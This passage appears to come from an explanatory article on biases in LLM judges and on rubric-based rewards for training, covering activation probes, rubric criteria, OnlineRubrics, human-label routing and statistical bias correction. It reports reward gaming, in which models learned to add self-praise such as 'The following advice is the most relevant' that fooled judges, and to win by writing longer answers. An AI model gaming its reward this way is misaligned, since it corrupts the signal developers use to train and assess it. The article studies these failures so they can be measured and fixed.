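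On the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, the verdicts of 50 open judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. The probe matched them 84.6% of the time. Answer length could explain much of that advantage, because always picking the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time on these pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, versus 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

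The advantage depended on the test. A simpler version of the probe beat verdicts averaged over both orders by 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, where length also predicts the label. On the other six benchmarks, it gained at most five points and sometimes did slightly worse. Reading the activations did not help on two tests in which judges rated one answer at a time against a rubric.

The researchers then edited the activations to see what caused the biases. Switching off the few components most involved in position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random components reduced it by about 3%. Removing the direction in the activations that represents length eliminated the judge's preference for longer answers but did not improve agreement with human labels.

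To test the effect on training, the researchers labelled LLMBar pairs in three ways and trained a small model on each set with DPO. On 80 held-out pairs, accuracy was 46.3% with the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with the original human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were already good, the probe's labels added only one to three points. The probe has to learn from human labels of similar pairs, so it partly extends human feedback to more pairs, and it can also learn the annotators' biases.

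In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's observations from its priorities without looking inside the model. They asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, those that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all found the second more specific.

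Seven people who compared 21 selected pairs also agreed more often on attributes (92.8%) than overall (57.6%). Much of the disagreement among people and among judges may therefore come from giving different weight to qualities they see in the same way. Factual accuracy is an exception, since judges who chose different winners agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64.2% of the time.

If a judge gives some attributes too much or too little weight, a developer can correct this without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes and used reference labels to learn how much each attribute should count. Average agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The learned weights reflect whatever standard the labels express, so labels that favour long answers would produce weights that favour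 length.

### Turning criteria into a reward

A rubric sets the priorities in advance. In Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer with those faults gets a lower reward. In one example, the request is for a way to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers meet it, but one also explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Both score 9 / 9 = 1, so training can't favour the better one.

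Suppose the developer adds 3 points for explaining why the test is specific and 2 for avoiding unrelated detail. The first answer then scores 14/14, or 1, and the second scores 9/14, or about 0.64.

These scores also give a preference for the answer with the higher score. Preferences derived this way can't form a cycle, but the order can still be wrong. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a verdict that one answer is better doesn't reveal which criteria either answer met.

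Whether a rubric avoids the problems of ratings depends on its criteria. Two careful judges should agree on whether an answer "mentions limewater turning milky", because that is a fact about the answer. A criterion such as "is clear" is still a rating, with only two possible scores, because the judge has to decide how clear is clear enough. When Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on individual criteria by hand, weighted agreement was 90.9%, and the disagreements were concentrated in more subjective criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

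A judge's general impression of an answer can also affect its verdict on each criterion. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion to limit this halo effect. Separate evaluators still leave biases that affect a single criterion, such as GPT-5's leniency towards its own failed code.

Adding a rubric can make judging worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write criteria after seeing only the prompt. When it judged with these rubrics, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. Some generated criteria may be irrelevant, reward the wrong quality, or overlap. For example, if "is detailed" and "is thorough" both carry weight, a long answer can earn credit twice for much the same thing.

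One method for improving a judge's rubric starts by showing the model eight sample answers. It splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. It then removes duplicates, puts less weight on criteria that tend to give the same result, and drops criteria that favour a weak model's answers over GPT-4o's. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 73.3%, and agreement with human preferences on another test rose from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7%.

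Better criteria may not explain the whole gain. Just showing GPT-4o the sample answers while it wrote the rubric raised its JudgeBench accuracy to 66.8%. Some of those answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that may have supplied correct solutions. The rule for dropping criteria also assumes that GPT-4o's answers are better, so it could favour GPT-4o's style when the method compares different models.

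Checking every criterion takes a lot of computation, and Xie and colleagues tried to reduce it with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training with the probe's rewards raised another model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Rewards from the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. Unlike Mukherjee and Sitaram, Xie and colleagues found that a probe helps with rubrics, perhaps because their small models often failed to produce a usable written verdict. But their probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it may reproduce GPT-4o's errors on the softer criteria.

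### New criteria from comparisons

A fixed rubric can miss faults that appear only during training. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge. Their method, OnlineRubrics, updates the rubric as the model changes:

1. The model in training and an earlier version of it each answer the prompt eight times.
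2. Another LLM compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns useful differences into new criteria with weights and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores each new answer separately on the old and new criteria.

This brings back comparison, although the LLM doesn't choose a winning answer. It still has to decide which differences are improvements, so a preference for a certain style can become a criterion in the rubric. Moonshot's critic does the reverse, using rubrics to guide its comparisons.

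The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward. The table shows its win rates on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers:

| Source of the reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall rating from a judge | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
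| Human rubrics plus criteria drawn from comparisons | 54.0% and 55.0% | 31.5% and 30.4% |

The last row covers two versions, which use different earlier models for comparison. Comparing answers produced more useful criteria than examining them one at a time, perhaps because it is easier to notice what one answer lacks when another has it.

Adjusting for length removes most of the improvement. Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16.4 points but left the length-adjusted win rate almost unchanged. Judging answers by separate criteria evidently did not stop the model from gaining by writing longer answers, possibly because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. OnlineRubrics kept a gain of two to three points after the adjustment. In a separate run on science and mathematics problems, it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with known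 answers, from 34.7% to as much as 38.1%.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

A rubric can reward only what someone has managed to write down. In October 2026, Spangher, Huang and colleagues, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much rubrics leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, with 317 million human judgements such as votes on answers, prizes for stories and decisions to accept academic papers.

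One study compared three kinds of model on each of 42 prediction tasks. The first used only measurements that a program can make. The second also used criteria that an LLM judge can apply. The third learned directly from the texts and the human judgements, so it could use patterns that nobody had described. The difference between the second and third models' results is an estimate of how much of the preference the written criteria missed.

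Programs and written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. The share they missed tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement. The more a preference model relied on written criteria, the more of that share it lost.

The researchers tried to find every useful criterion and to remove misleading signals such as the time of a post. They don't claim to have proved that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge, and some of it could still be a shared bias that nobody has named. Rankings used for training can therefore carry information about taste that a rubric misses, but developers can't easily inspect that information.

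### Spending a small budget of human labels

Developers can also send only the difficult pairs to people, as in the mixed pipelines that Lambert describes. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a routing problem, in which a system decides whether a person or an AI should label each pair.

Suppose a judge labels 8,000 easy pairs with 90% accuracy and 2,000 hard ones with 60% accuracy, or 84% overall. Suppose people are also 90% accurate on the easy pairs but 80% accurate on the hard ones. If people label all the hard pairs instead of the judge, overall accuracy rises to 88%. If they label 2,000 pairs chosen at random, it rises only to about 85%.

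The benefit of routing hard pairs to people depends on identifying those pairs, and a biased judge can be confidently wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the strength of a judge's verdict was worse than chance at identifying its errors. Confidence measured from the judge's activations worked much better. Disagreement within a panel is another possible signal, but Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the MNLI items on which they all agreed, and routing based on disagreement would send none of those items to people.

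Another approach uses human labels to measure a judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 57% of 10,000 pairs. People and the judge then both label 500 similar pairs. If the judge chooses the longer answer in 58% of them and people choose it in 39%, the estimated bias is 19 points, and the corrected figure for the large set is 57 − 19 = 38%. Adding the 500 human labels to the judge's 10,000 would lower the figure only to about 56%.

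*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies this correction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = loss on the large set with the judge's labels − (loss on the small set with the judge's labels − loss on the small set with human labels)

The judge's systematic errors cancel out on average, whatever their cause, if there are enough human labels, but the correction is noisy when there are few. In the example, if the judge and people disagree on a quarter of the 500 pairs, the estimated bias has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

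The mathematical guarantees hold only if the human labels represent the preferences that the developer wants and the prompts in both sets come from the same distribution. The answers may come from different models, but the method then has to give more weight to human-labelled answers that resemble those in the large set. The weights are ratios of the answers' probabilities under the two models, and they can become extreme. If one model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the other does, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1^100, or almost 14,000. A few pairs with such large weights could dominate the correction.

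For the DPO version, the researchers prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one available. They prove a stronger guarantee for a second method, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, showing that no comparable method could be more precise. This guarantee applies to estimating how often people would prefer a fixed model's answers, but not to training a new model. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, both methods came close to the results of training on all the available clean labels. Some of those labels came from models standing in for people, so the experiments only partly test the methods against human preferences.

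This kind of correction can remove a preference that only the judge has, and it can reduce a learned bias to the level found in the human labels. If people also favour longer answers when they see them side by side, the corrected loss will keep that preference. Removing it would require asking a different question or using an outside standard.

### Where training needs no preference judgement

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result of that check as the reward, so position bias, self-preference and formatting bias don't affect it. The check can still be incomplete, for example when software tests miss a bug.

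Checkable rewards don't cover every quality that people care about, even in technical fields. In the data that Spangher and colleagues collected, people also chose which code changes to merge and which mathematical answers to vote for. Programs and written criteria together failed to capture 8% to 26% of the preference in mathematics and 8% to 28% in software, depending on the task.
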